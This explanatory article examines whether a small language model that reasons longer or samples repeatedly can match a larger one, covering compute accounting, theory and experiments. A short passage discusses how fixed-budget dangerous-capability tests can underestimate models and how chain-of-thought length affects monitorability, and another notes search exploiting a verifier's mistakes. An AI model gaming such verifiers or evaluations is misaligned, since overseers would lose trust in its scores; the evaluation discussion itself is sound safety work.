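# Can a small AI model that thinks longer match a larger one that thinks briefly? The evidence and its consequences for safety evaluation

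## Model size, thinking time and what counts as a match

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and there are two main ways to get better answers. A developer can build a larger model, which performs more arithmetic for each piece, or a developer or user can have a model of a given size write out more reasoning before it answers. Both methods use more computation, and within limits one can replace the other, so a small model that reasons at length can match a much larger one that answers quickly.

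A small model that thinks longer can match a larger one on some tasks but not others. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues gave a Google language model extra computation on high-school competition mathematics. It could outperform a model about fourteen times its size on the kinds of problem it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, the extra computation helped very little, and using a larger model worked better. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) reports that, among models that handle images as well as text, a large model with a short response performs about as well as a small one with added reasoning. On *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks for lists of facts, the most accurate of four models compared for their use of text also wrote the least, which suggests that stored knowledge matters more there than length of reasoning. Longer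 thinking can also make up for only a limited gap in size. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing and AI, says the useful range is often a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with diminishing returns outside it.

### Parameters, tokens and reasoning effort

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. An "8B" model has eight billion. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at each step. Mixtral 8×7B, for instance, has eight "expert" blocks in each layer and sends each piece of text through two of them (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*). The computation such a model needs to write text depends on its number of active parameters, the ones in use at a given step.

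The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is about three quarters of an English word. In most of the research, "thinking longer" means writing a longer chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Switching thinking on can raise scores considerably, even for a very small model. *Exstill* (2026) cites scores on graduate-level science questions for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open Chinese model, which scored 55.9 with thinking and 41.7 without.

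Most providers now let customers set how long a model thinks. OpenAI lists reasoning efforts from "none" to "max", though not every model supports every setting, and a response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Customers pay the output rate for these tokens, although OpenAI's API does not show them the text. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes one way to train a model to follow such a setting. During training, the developer puts an effort label in the model's instructions and penalizes each token the model writes, more heavily when the label is lower. The model learns to write less under lower effort labels.

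An effort setting therefore reflects learned behavior rather than a fixed number of tokens. "High" on one model may mean fewer tokens than "medium" on another, and the same setting yields more text on a hard problem than on an easy one. A token budget sets only a maximum. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally stopped short of its thinking budget on competition mathematics. Without token counts for both models, a claim that a small model at high effort equals a large one at low effort is therefore little help in comparing their costs.

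### One long attempt or many

Serial thinking uses the extra text to extend a single line of reasoning, so later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. Anthropic found that accuracy on mathematics rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points. Parallel thinking uses the extra text for several independent attempts at the same problem and then chooses among their answers.

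If a model makes k independent attempts at a problem and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call coverage, or pass@k. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. Finding the right answer among the ten is easy if there is a checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Without one, the usual choices are a majority vote or a second model that scores the candidates. A majority vote fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it is right. Anthropic used a scoring model with the equivalent of 256 samples per question to reach 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

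Whether a model should revise one answer or make fresh attempts depends on the problem. Snell and colleagues found that easy questions were best handled by using all the computation to revise one answer repeatedly, while harder ones often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. They suggest this is because revision makes local repairs, which help a model that is already roughly on track, whereas a model with the wrong approach needs to try another.

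### Counting the computation

Two approximations turn size and length of text into computation. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute (the cost of running the trained model) ≈ 2 × parameters × generated tokens

Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The factor of two arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training also needs a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, explains that this pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one because it involves one calculation for the weights and another for the inputs. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter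 to the forward pass's two, for a total of about six per token.

A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 20,000 tokens, about 15,000 words, uses 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 20,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A model with 80 billion parameters that writes 2,000 tokens uses the same amount, 2 × (80 × 10⁹) × 2,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, because it is ten times larger but writes a tenth as many tokens.

The rule is rough, and it underestimates the small model's computation by a larger fraction than the large model's. It leaves out most of the computation for attention, the operation by which each new token draws on all the earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because they mostly worked with stretches of 1,024 tokens, but at 20,000 tokens it is no longer small. For an 8-billion-parameter model of a common shape (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers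 wide) writing that many tokens, a fuller formula from Prucs and colleagues adds about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a third of the rule's estimate. For an 80-billion-parameter model writing 2,000 tokens, it adds one or two percent.

Counting the prompt has the opposite effect. Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, so a 1,000-token question adds 50% to the large model's compute but only 5% to the small model's, because the small model writes far more tokens. An "equal compute" comparison based on the simple rule could easily be off by a third in either direction.

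### What a comparison can hold equal

Studies of the trade-off between model size and thinking time hold different things equal: the score, the inference compute, the total compute including training, the cost in money, or the waiting time. The same two models can match on one of these and differ widely on another. Suppose that developers trained both models in the example on 10 trillion tokens, and that the small one writes 150 tokens a second at $0.50 per million output tokens, while the large one writes 50 tokens a second at $2.50 per million. These speeds and prices are illustrative.

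| | 8 billion parameters, 20,000 tokens | 80 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for one answer | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Price of one answer | 1 cent | half a cent |
| Waiting time | 133 seconds | 40 seconds |

The table has no row for the score because nothing in it determines the score. Two models can use the same amount of computation and differ widely in accuracy. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes two ways to compare models on score and cost. One can fix the spending and compare scores, or fix a score and compare the least spending needed to reach it. The fixed-score method fails when a model cannot reach the target however much is spent, as happens with small models on problems beyond their ability. Equal averages can also mislead, because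 two models that both score 70% may fail on different questions.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares how many inference tokens different models needed to reach the same score. Models at one level of training compute needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Models with a tenth of that training compute needed 1.6 million, about fourteen times as many. This fits an earlier estimate in Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that a developer could cut training compute tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute for inference. But MIRI counted tokens, and if the models with less training compute were also smaller, as is usual, each of their tokens took less computation, so the gap in computation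 was less than fourteenfold.

Studies that set out to compare lengths of reasoning often leave inference compute unequal. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small, low-power processors, found that an 8-billion-parameter model averaging 811 tokens was more accurate than a 14-billion-parameter model writing about 92. It was less accurate than the same 14-billion-parameter model writing 374. By the simple rule, the small model used about five times as much computation as its rival where it won, and about a quarter more where it lost. So longer reasoning did make up for smaller size, but it was not a bargain. (The two models also came from different families, so size was not the only difference between them.)

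Bringing training into the account favours the small model, by an amount that depends on how much use the models will get. Snell and colleagues worked out the exchange for two models trained on the same amount of text. If the large model has M times as many parameters, the small one can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens) × (M − 1)

before its total bill catches up, where the inference tokens are all those that the large model will ever generate. They considered cases from heavy use, with 22 times as many inference tokens as training tokens, to light use, with 0.16 times as many. In the example M is 10. Under heavy use the factor is about 11, and the small model can write some 22,000 tokens for each 2,000 that the large one writes. Under light use the factor is about 179, which allows nearly 360,000. A claim of "equal total compute" could describe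 either case, and the small model's chances are plainly not the same in both.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits on computation for training and for inference. Under the inference limit, a smaller model gets more attempts. One attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model uses as much computation as eight to nine attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model. When repeated attempts were taken into account, the best model to train was much smaller than the standard recipe recommends, and was trained on far more text for its size.

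Most users see what a model costs in dollars, which depends on the provider's pricing as well as the amount of computation. Raschka reproduces a chart that plots score against price for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The curves overlap, so a smaller model at higher effort sometimes reaches about the same score as a larger one at lower effort for about the same price. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether the two also use about the same amount of computation.

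Serial and parallel thinking differ most in waiting time. A model writes the tokens of one attempt in order, so the small model in the example would have to write ten times as fast as the large one to finish at the same moment. If it instead makes ten attempts of 2,000 tokens side by side, it uses roughly the same computation and finishes in about 13 seconds, ahead of the large model. But each attempt is short, and something has to choose among the ten answers.

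Running time also depends on moving a model's parameters out of memory, which FLOP counts leave out. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, included these transfers in their estimates of running time and found that a larger model answering once can be more efficient than a smaller one with heavily scaled inference. Prucs and colleagues, who counted FLOP, found that models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with long reasoning often equalled models of 30 billion or more while using fewer FLOP. The results probably differ partly because the papers measured different things and partly because they tested different models. Prucs and colleagues included models trained specifically to reason, while Wunderlich and colleagues used two general-purpose Llama models and had them vote, debate or combine answers.

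A score on a test for dangerous abilities describes a model at a particular token budget. A model that fails at 2,000 tokens may pass at 20,000, and a reader given only the score can't tell whether it would. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that tests at a fixed budget can systematically underestimate the newest models, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of inference compute instead of as a single number. Models with equal scores can also differ in how much reasoning an overseer gets to read. In the worked example, the small model writes about 15,000 words of reasoning and the large one 1,500. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model at higher effort can be easier to monitor than a larger one of comparable capability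 at low effort.

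## Why longer thinking can replace size, and where it cannot

Longer reasoning can replace size because both let a model do more computation in sequence. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. A model with 32 layers that answers immediately therefore has 32 sequential stages of computation, however long the question is. When it writes a token and reads it back as input, it can build on that intermediate result through another 32 stages.

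In the earlier example, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 20,000 tokens and one with 80 billion wrote 2,000, using roughly equal computation. If the small model has 32 layers and the large one 80, the small one goes through 640,000 stages in sequence and the large one 160,000. The large model does far more computation at each stage, but the small model has four times as many stages, which can help when a problem consists of many small steps that each depend on the last.

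### What a chain of thought makes computable

Even with ideal parameters, a transformer without a chain of thought can solve a problem at every input length only if the problem belongs to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC⁰. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements probably isn't, because each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before.

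The table gives the main results, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey. The input has n tokens.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve in one pass over the input, and some others |
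| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10. A chain that short adds little because there are few enough possible chains of that length for a shallow circuit to work through all of them in parallel.

The lower two rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token per machine step. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the machine's current memory cell, the transformer uses attention to look up the last token that recorded a change there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar construction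 for circuits, showing that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each token holds the output of one gate, and attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs.

Both constructions idealize the network. Merrill and Sabharwal assume numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, attention split evenly among the best-matching tokens, and small changes to the masking and normalization in each layer. Li and colleagues need only constant precision, but they allow a different transformer for each input length. The claim that a chain of thought adds power also rests partly on conjecture. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody had ruled out as of August 2026 that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The gain is certain for transformers with constant precision, because without a chain of thought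 they cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

The constructions show that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. Li and colleagues tested this on small transformers. One task was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. With one, the models did well. Some models received the same intermediate results as training labels but could not write them out before answering. They did worse than the models that could on all three tasks that theorists believe to be inherently serial, which suggests that the extra computation helped, not just the extra information in training. However, the researchers designed the chains by hand and supplied the correct earlier steps during testing, so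 the experiment shows only that a shallow model can follow a good chain it has been given.

The tokens also have to contain intermediate results. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote dots instead of reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly.

Extra layers also lengthen the sequence, and on some problems they do so more efficiently than extra tokens. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal studied the problems in the second row of the table, those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. A transformer can solve them if its number of layers grows with log n, where n is the input length. Under standard conjectures, a chain of thought has to grow faster than log n, and a model with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows faster than any power of n. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers,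 as in the smaller Llama 3.1, are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols, and that the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter version are enough for up to 440,000.

A 32-layer model can handle more than 107 symbols by writing about one token per symbol, as in the 2023 construction. Longer thinking can therefore replace size here, but to match the larger model at its limit, the smaller one would have to write 440,000 tokens where the larger one could answer at once.

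Some problems need a long chain of thought whatever the model's size. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that once the chain is at least as long as the input, slightly more reasoning always makes some new problem solvable. For an input of length n, some problems can be solved by a transformer using about n^1.01 tokens, but not by a transformer of any fixed size using only a constant multiple of n. The proof starts from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Because transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, a rough version of that theorem applies to transformers, with the longer chain being the ninth power of the shorter. Padding the input with blank symbols narrows this gap by making a given chain shorter relative to its input. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit,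 so a larger model might still not need the longer chain on a test with questions of ordinary length.

### Errors in a long chain

Those theorems concern a network that computes every step correctly. A real model sometimes gets a step wrong, and a longer chain gives it more chances to do so. If all n steps of a solution must be right, and each is independently right with probability q, the whole solution is right with probability qⁿ. Over 500 steps, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds about 0.7% of the time, while one with 99.9% accuracy succeeds about 61% of the time. A larger model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore succeed at a long task where a smaller one almost always fails.

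The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. Real mistakes often cluster, because a model that misreads a question will get many later steps wrong. For a given average accuracy, clustering leaves more chains with no mistakes, so qⁿ is too low.

The calculation is also too pessimistic if the model can correct its mistakes. Suppose a model with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine in ten of its mistakes before they do any harm. Its effective error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and its chance of finishing 500 steps correctly rises from 0.7% to 61%. This matches a model with 99.9% accuracy per step that doesn't check its work, though the checking uses some extra tokens. But if checking also leads the model to spoil one in every 200 correct steps, its chance of success drops to about 5%. How far longer thinking can make up for a small model's mistakes therefore depends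 on how well the model can tell wrong steps from right ones.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, use a weaker assumption to work out how long a chain should be. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is never more than the sum of the chances for each step, whether or not the mistakes are independent. They treat each step as a choice among m options, and argue that the error of such a choice grows in proportion to

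m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where D is the amount of training data and d is the number of dimensions that the model effectively uses to represent its input. A direct answer is a single choice among all N possible answers. A chain of n steps reaches the same N answers through a series of smaller choices, with mⁿ = N, and its error grows with n × m^(2/d).

Suppose there are a million possible answers and d is 4. On this scale, the error of a direct answer is 1,000. Six steps with ten options each bring it down to 19. Twenty steps with two options each also reach about a million answers, but the error rises to 28 because each choice is only slightly easier and there are many more of them. The error is lowest at (2/d) × ln N steps, which is about seven here.

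This best length falls as d rises. In the example, doubling d to 8 halves it to between three and four steps. Nadgir and colleagues argue that a larger, more capable model captures more of the dimensions that matter for a task, so it should do best with a shorter chain. If they are right, a small model's best length is longer than a large model's, and a small model that is still behind at its best length can't catch up by making the same chain longer.

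The evidence for this is still thin. Nadgir and colleagues did not test the effect of model size, but cite earlier experiments in which larger models did best after training on shorter reasoning. They varied the length of reasoning in two language models on mathematics problems. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, but they say this does not prove that a best length exists, and the hardest competition problems showed no clear one. Their theory also assumes that the model can already identify the plausible next steps and only has to choose among them, so it does not cover a small model that never generates the right step as an option.

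Le and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this prediction because it applies to a network with ideal parameters, which can solve more problems with longer chains. Nadgir and colleagues describe a network that learned from limited data and makes mistakes.

### Repeated attempts

A model that has gone wrong can also start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, since 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13. If p is zero, coverage stays at zero however large k becomes. When p is small but not zero, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts, which is 35 when p is 2% and about 7,000 when p is 0.01%.

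By the simple rule for inference compute, a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten attempts with the same compute as one attempt of the same length by the large model. When success is rare, ten attempts are nearly ten times as likely as one to produce a success. The small model can then match the large model's single attempt on a problem only if its success rate per attempt is at least about a tenth of the large model's. This fits Snell and colleagues' finding that extra computation helped mainly on problems the model already solved some of the time.

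A model's average success rate on a single attempt is a poor predictor of how many problems it will solve with repeated attempts. Two models could each solve 2% of a test's problems on the first attempt but differ widely in coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, after 100 attempts. If the first model has a 2% chance on every problem, its coverage will be 87%. If the second has a 4% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, its coverage will be 49%, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%.

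How quickly repeated attempts reduce failures depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1), so 99 attempts leave 1% of the problems unsolved. If very hard problems are more common than that, failures fall more slowly. The share of problems left unsolved often follows a power law, k^(−β), where a smaller β means more very hard problems. Making a hundred times as many attempts reduces failures to a hundredth if β = 1, but only to a tenth if β = 0.5.

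*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) shows how training changes this exponent in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Some problems are hard by nature, and others are hard only because the model has not yet learned enough. Early in training, many are of the second kind, so failures fall slowly as attempts increase. More training data makes these problems easier, so failures fall faster and the exponent rises until only the naturally hard problems limit it. Levi concludes that a developer should spend on training until the exponent levels off, and on repeated attempts after that. If this holds for language models, repeated attempts are a poor substitute for more training in a small model that has had little training.

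Levi also fine-tuned a small language model on a larger model's solutions to school mathematics problems, using between 10 and 6,309 solutions. The curve became steeper with more data and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. But the theory covers only a single linear layer on top of fixed features, and it holds the architecture constant. It describes the trade-off between training data and attempts, and Levi leaves open how the final exponent depends on the model. The theory also assumes that every problem has some chance of success, which excludes the case where p is zero.

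### Choosing the right answer

A user still has to pick one answer from the attempts. The model with a 2% success rate produces, on average, two correct answers and 98 wrong ones in 100 attempts, so choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 2%. The user needs a verifier, which is a program or model that identifies correct answers, to turn 87% coverage into close to 87% accuracy.

The verifier has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are correct, and that the verifier accepts all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones. In 100 attempts it will accept about two correct answers and five wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right only 29% of the time. More attempts do not help, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. For the choice to be right 95% of the time, the verifier could accept only about one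 in a thousand wrong answers. A good set of tests may come close to this for many programming tasks, and a proof checker does for formal mathematics. Such reliability is much harder to achieve for an essay or a research plan.

When a verifier scores candidate answers, generating more of them can make the result worse. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyzed a simple statistical model in which a judge scores k candidate answers and tends to select high-scoring ones. If the judge's standard is close to the truth, the error keeps falling as k grows. If it is far off, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a bad answer that the judge overrates. They saw the same pattern when language models judged other language models' answers to school mathematics problems. Their analysis also found that extra inference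 compute helps less as the task gets harder. A small model that relies on many attempts may therefore need a judge better than itself, and any comparison with a larger model should count the judge's computation.

### Missing facts

Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model never stored and was not given. If the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century engineer is in neither the model's parameters nor its prompt, the model can only guess. Longer reasoning can still derive a new fact from stored ones, such as an engineer's age at death from the dates of birth and death. It may also help the model recall a stored fact that it would not have produced straight away.

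More attempts can raise a model's coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, without giving it the knowledge it lacks. A model that guesses a birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries, but its coverage reaches 94% after 1,000 tries because it has guessed most of the dates in the year. Nothing in its reasoning can show which date is correct, so only a verifier with access to the fact could pick it out.

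Size limits how many facts a model can store. Eight billion parameters of 16 bits each hold at most 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, and 80 billion parameters hold ten times as much. The capacity for facts must be lower, since the same parameters also store grammar, reasoning methods and everything else the model has learned. A small model can hold a fact that a larger one lacks if its training text covered the subject better. But the larger model has room for more obscure facts overall, and thinking longer does not increase the small model's capacity.

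A search tool lets a small model use facts it hasn't stored, because the pages it finds become part of the prompt. The model still has to write a query, decide which results to trust and use what it reads correctly. Thinking longer can help with each of these steps, so when search is available it can make up for some missing knowledge. The model also needs some stored knowledge to begin with, because it is unlikely to search by name for a technique it knows nothing about. A test without search measures both stored knowledge and reasoning, so a small model's score may be a poor guide to what it could do with internet access.

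## Experiments with repeated sampling and search

Researchers measured the trade-off between training and thinking time in a board game before they measured it in language models. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs chose their moves with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. Searching a larger tree amounts to thinking longer, and Jones varied the tree's size from 1 position to 512. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training compute would need about 225 times as much search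 compute.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much less useful than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Hex suits search unusually well because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. A language model working on a mathematics problem has no equivalent check on its work, so researchers usually have to build one.

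### Revision and search on competition mathematics

Snell and colleagues ran their 2024 experiments on PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, using 500 questions from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They wanted questions where the model already had the basic knowledge and mainly needed to draw the right inferences from it. Prompting alone did not get the model to revise or check its work effectively, so they trained separate versions for revising and checking.

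To train the reviser, the researchers sampled 64 answers at a time and built examples in which up to four wrong answers led to a right one. They favoured wrong answers whose text resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to repair a mistake instead of starting over. The trained model could revise well beyond four rounds, and its accuracy rose gradually with further revisions. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers chose among all the answers in a sequence, by vote or with a verifier, instead of taking the last one.

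Their verifier scored each step of a solution. They first trained it on existing human judgments, but even simple searches could exploit its mistakes. They then estimated each step's value by having the model finish the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reached the right answer.

The simplest way to use this verifier is best-of-N, in which the model writes N full solutions and the verifier picks one. In beam search, the model writes several candidates for each step, and the verifier keeps the most promising ones for the model to continue. Beam search did better at small budgets, but its advantage shrank and often disappeared as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. On easy questions, giving beam search a larger budget lowered accuracy. It tended to find solutions that the verifier overrated, including some that ended in repetitive filler and others only a step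 or two long. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on moderately hard questions, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

Since the best method depended on difficulty, Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels and chose a method for each. This nearly matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example with 16 solutions instead of 64. However, they measured difficulty by sampling 2,048 answers to every question, eight times as many as their largest search used, and did not count this compute. To see any such saving on a single question, a user would need a way to judge its difficulty with much less compute.

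They then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters. The larger model answered each question once, always taking the most probable next token, with no revision or search. To find out how much thinking the small model could do for the same total bill, let X be its training compute and Y its inference compute when it answers everything once. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, costs M(X + Y). The small model costs X + fY if it uses f times as much inference compute, so the bills are equal when f = M + (M − 1)(X/Y). Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so X/Y is three times the ratio of training tokens to inference tokens. This gives the formula quoted earlier:

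f = M + 3 × (D_pretrain ÷ D_inference) × (M − 1)

With M = 14, the three levels of use that they considered give very different allowances.

| Expected use | Inference tokens per training token | Inference compute allowed to the small model, relative to answering once |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.16 | 258 times |
| Moderate | 0.79 | 63 times |
| Heavy | 22 | 16 times |

Letting the smaller model think longer generally worked better than using the larger model on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on harder ones when expected use was light. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, and on more of the test as expected use grew. Snell and colleagues concluded that compute spent on pretraining and compute spent on thinking are not interchangeable one for one.

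If the comparison had ignored training and held only inference compute equal, the small model would have been allowed 14 times its baseline inference compute. The heavy-use case, where the small model did worst, is close to that, at 16 times. Much of the small model's success in the other two cases came from using compute saved in training for inference. That saving matters to a developer deciding which model to build, but a user choosing between two finished models doesn't get it.

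The comparison favoured the small model in some other ways. The small model had a specially trained reviser or verifier, which the larger model lacked, and the researchers used the known answers to sort the questions by difficulty. The larger model was trained on no more text than the small one, and they left open how it would have done with more. The experiment also predates today's reasoning models, which revise their work within a single chain of thought. Snell and colleagues had expected later models to learn revision and checking as part of their ordinary training.

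### Small models at small budgets

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared more model sizes, using the same method for choosing answers with each. Five models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, each wrote many solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A reward model, which is a kind of verifier, scored the solutions, and the final answer came from a vote weighted by those scores.

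The small models did best at low budgets, where they could afford more votes. Their accuracy then levelled off and the larger models overtook them. The researchers fitted a formula for the best number of parameters, N, at a budget of C FLOP per question:

log₁₀ C = 1.19 × log₁₀ N + 2.03

The best model for a budget of 2 × 10¹² FLOP has about 430 million parameters, and the best model for ten times that budget has about 3 billion. When the budget grows tenfold, the best model is about seven times larger but generates only about 1.4 times as many tokens, so most of the increase should go into model size.

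Wu and colleagues also proved why the accuracy of majority voting levels off. With unlimited samples, the vote is right on exactly those questions where the model's most common answer is correct, and accuracy approaches this limit exponentially fast. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. With enough samples, the vote will almost certainly be right if the most common wrong answer turns up 25% of the time, but wrong if it turns up 35% of the time, even though the right answer will almost certainly be among the samples. Weighting the votes with a reward model changes which questions the vote gets right, but accuracy still has a ceiling.

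A second set of experiments compared 7-billion- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a model specialized in mathematics. The smaller one reached about the same accuracy with half the FLOP. But the reward model used to score solutions had 34 billion parameters, and the FLOP figures seem to leave it out, because they are identical for majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model, and for picking the highest-scored solution, which does. Scoring the small model's solutions with a reward model of this size would take nearly five times as much compute as generating them. With scoring included for both models, the smaller one would need almost 50% more compute than the larger one.

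Plain majority voting avoids this problem, but its results were mixed. On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0% with 32 solutions and used slightly less compute than the larger model, which scored 39.9% with 8. On grade-school problems, the larger model scored 84.3% and the smaller one 80.0%.

Both models did better with a tree search designed by Wu and colleagues, which generates more continuations of the partial solutions with higher reward scores. With 32 solutions from this search, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% on competition problems. This was slightly higher than its score with 256 ordinary solutions, which took about seven times as much compute. With the same search, the larger model scored 49.2%, using nearly five times as much compute as the smaller one.

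### A 3-billion-parameter model against one with 405 billion

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using search and a verifier, with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% on the 500 MATH questions that Snell and colleagues used, against 71.4% for the large model. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, it scored 30.0% against 23.3%, a difference of two problems. The 1-billion-parameter model needed 512 candidate solutions to beat the large model on MATH, by 72.2% to 71.4%, and scored only 10.0% on AIME.

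The small models had help from separate verifier models. Liu and colleagues tested seven verifiers with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, but their main comparison doesn't list which one was used with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Verifier size affected scores where they reported it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88.0% on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 91.0% with the 72-billion-parameter one. If the Llama model also used the largest verifier, most of the combined system's parameters were in the verifier.

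They also report that the small model used less inference compute than the large one, 3.07 × 10¹⁷ FLOP against 4.25 × 10¹⁷. These look like totals for all 500 MATH questions, excluding the verifier's compute. They are consistent with the small model writing 256 solutions of about 400 tokens to each question and the large model writing about 1,000 tokens per question. If the verifier read each of the small model's tokens once, the totals would be roughly as follows.

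| Verifier | Verifier's compute (FLOP) | Total for the small model and verifier (FLOP) | Relative to the 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | n/a | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 times |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 times |
| 7 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 times |
| 72 billion parameters | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 18 times |

Running even the smallest verifier takes up all the compute saved by using the small model. The small model scored higher than the large one, but probably used more inference compute.

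The large model wrote only one chain of thought per question, without the search and verifier that the small model had. Liu and colleagues didn't test the large model with search, but they tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on the MATH questions with and without it.

| Qwen2.5 model | One chain of thought | With search and a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 31.6% | 76.4% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 87.6% |
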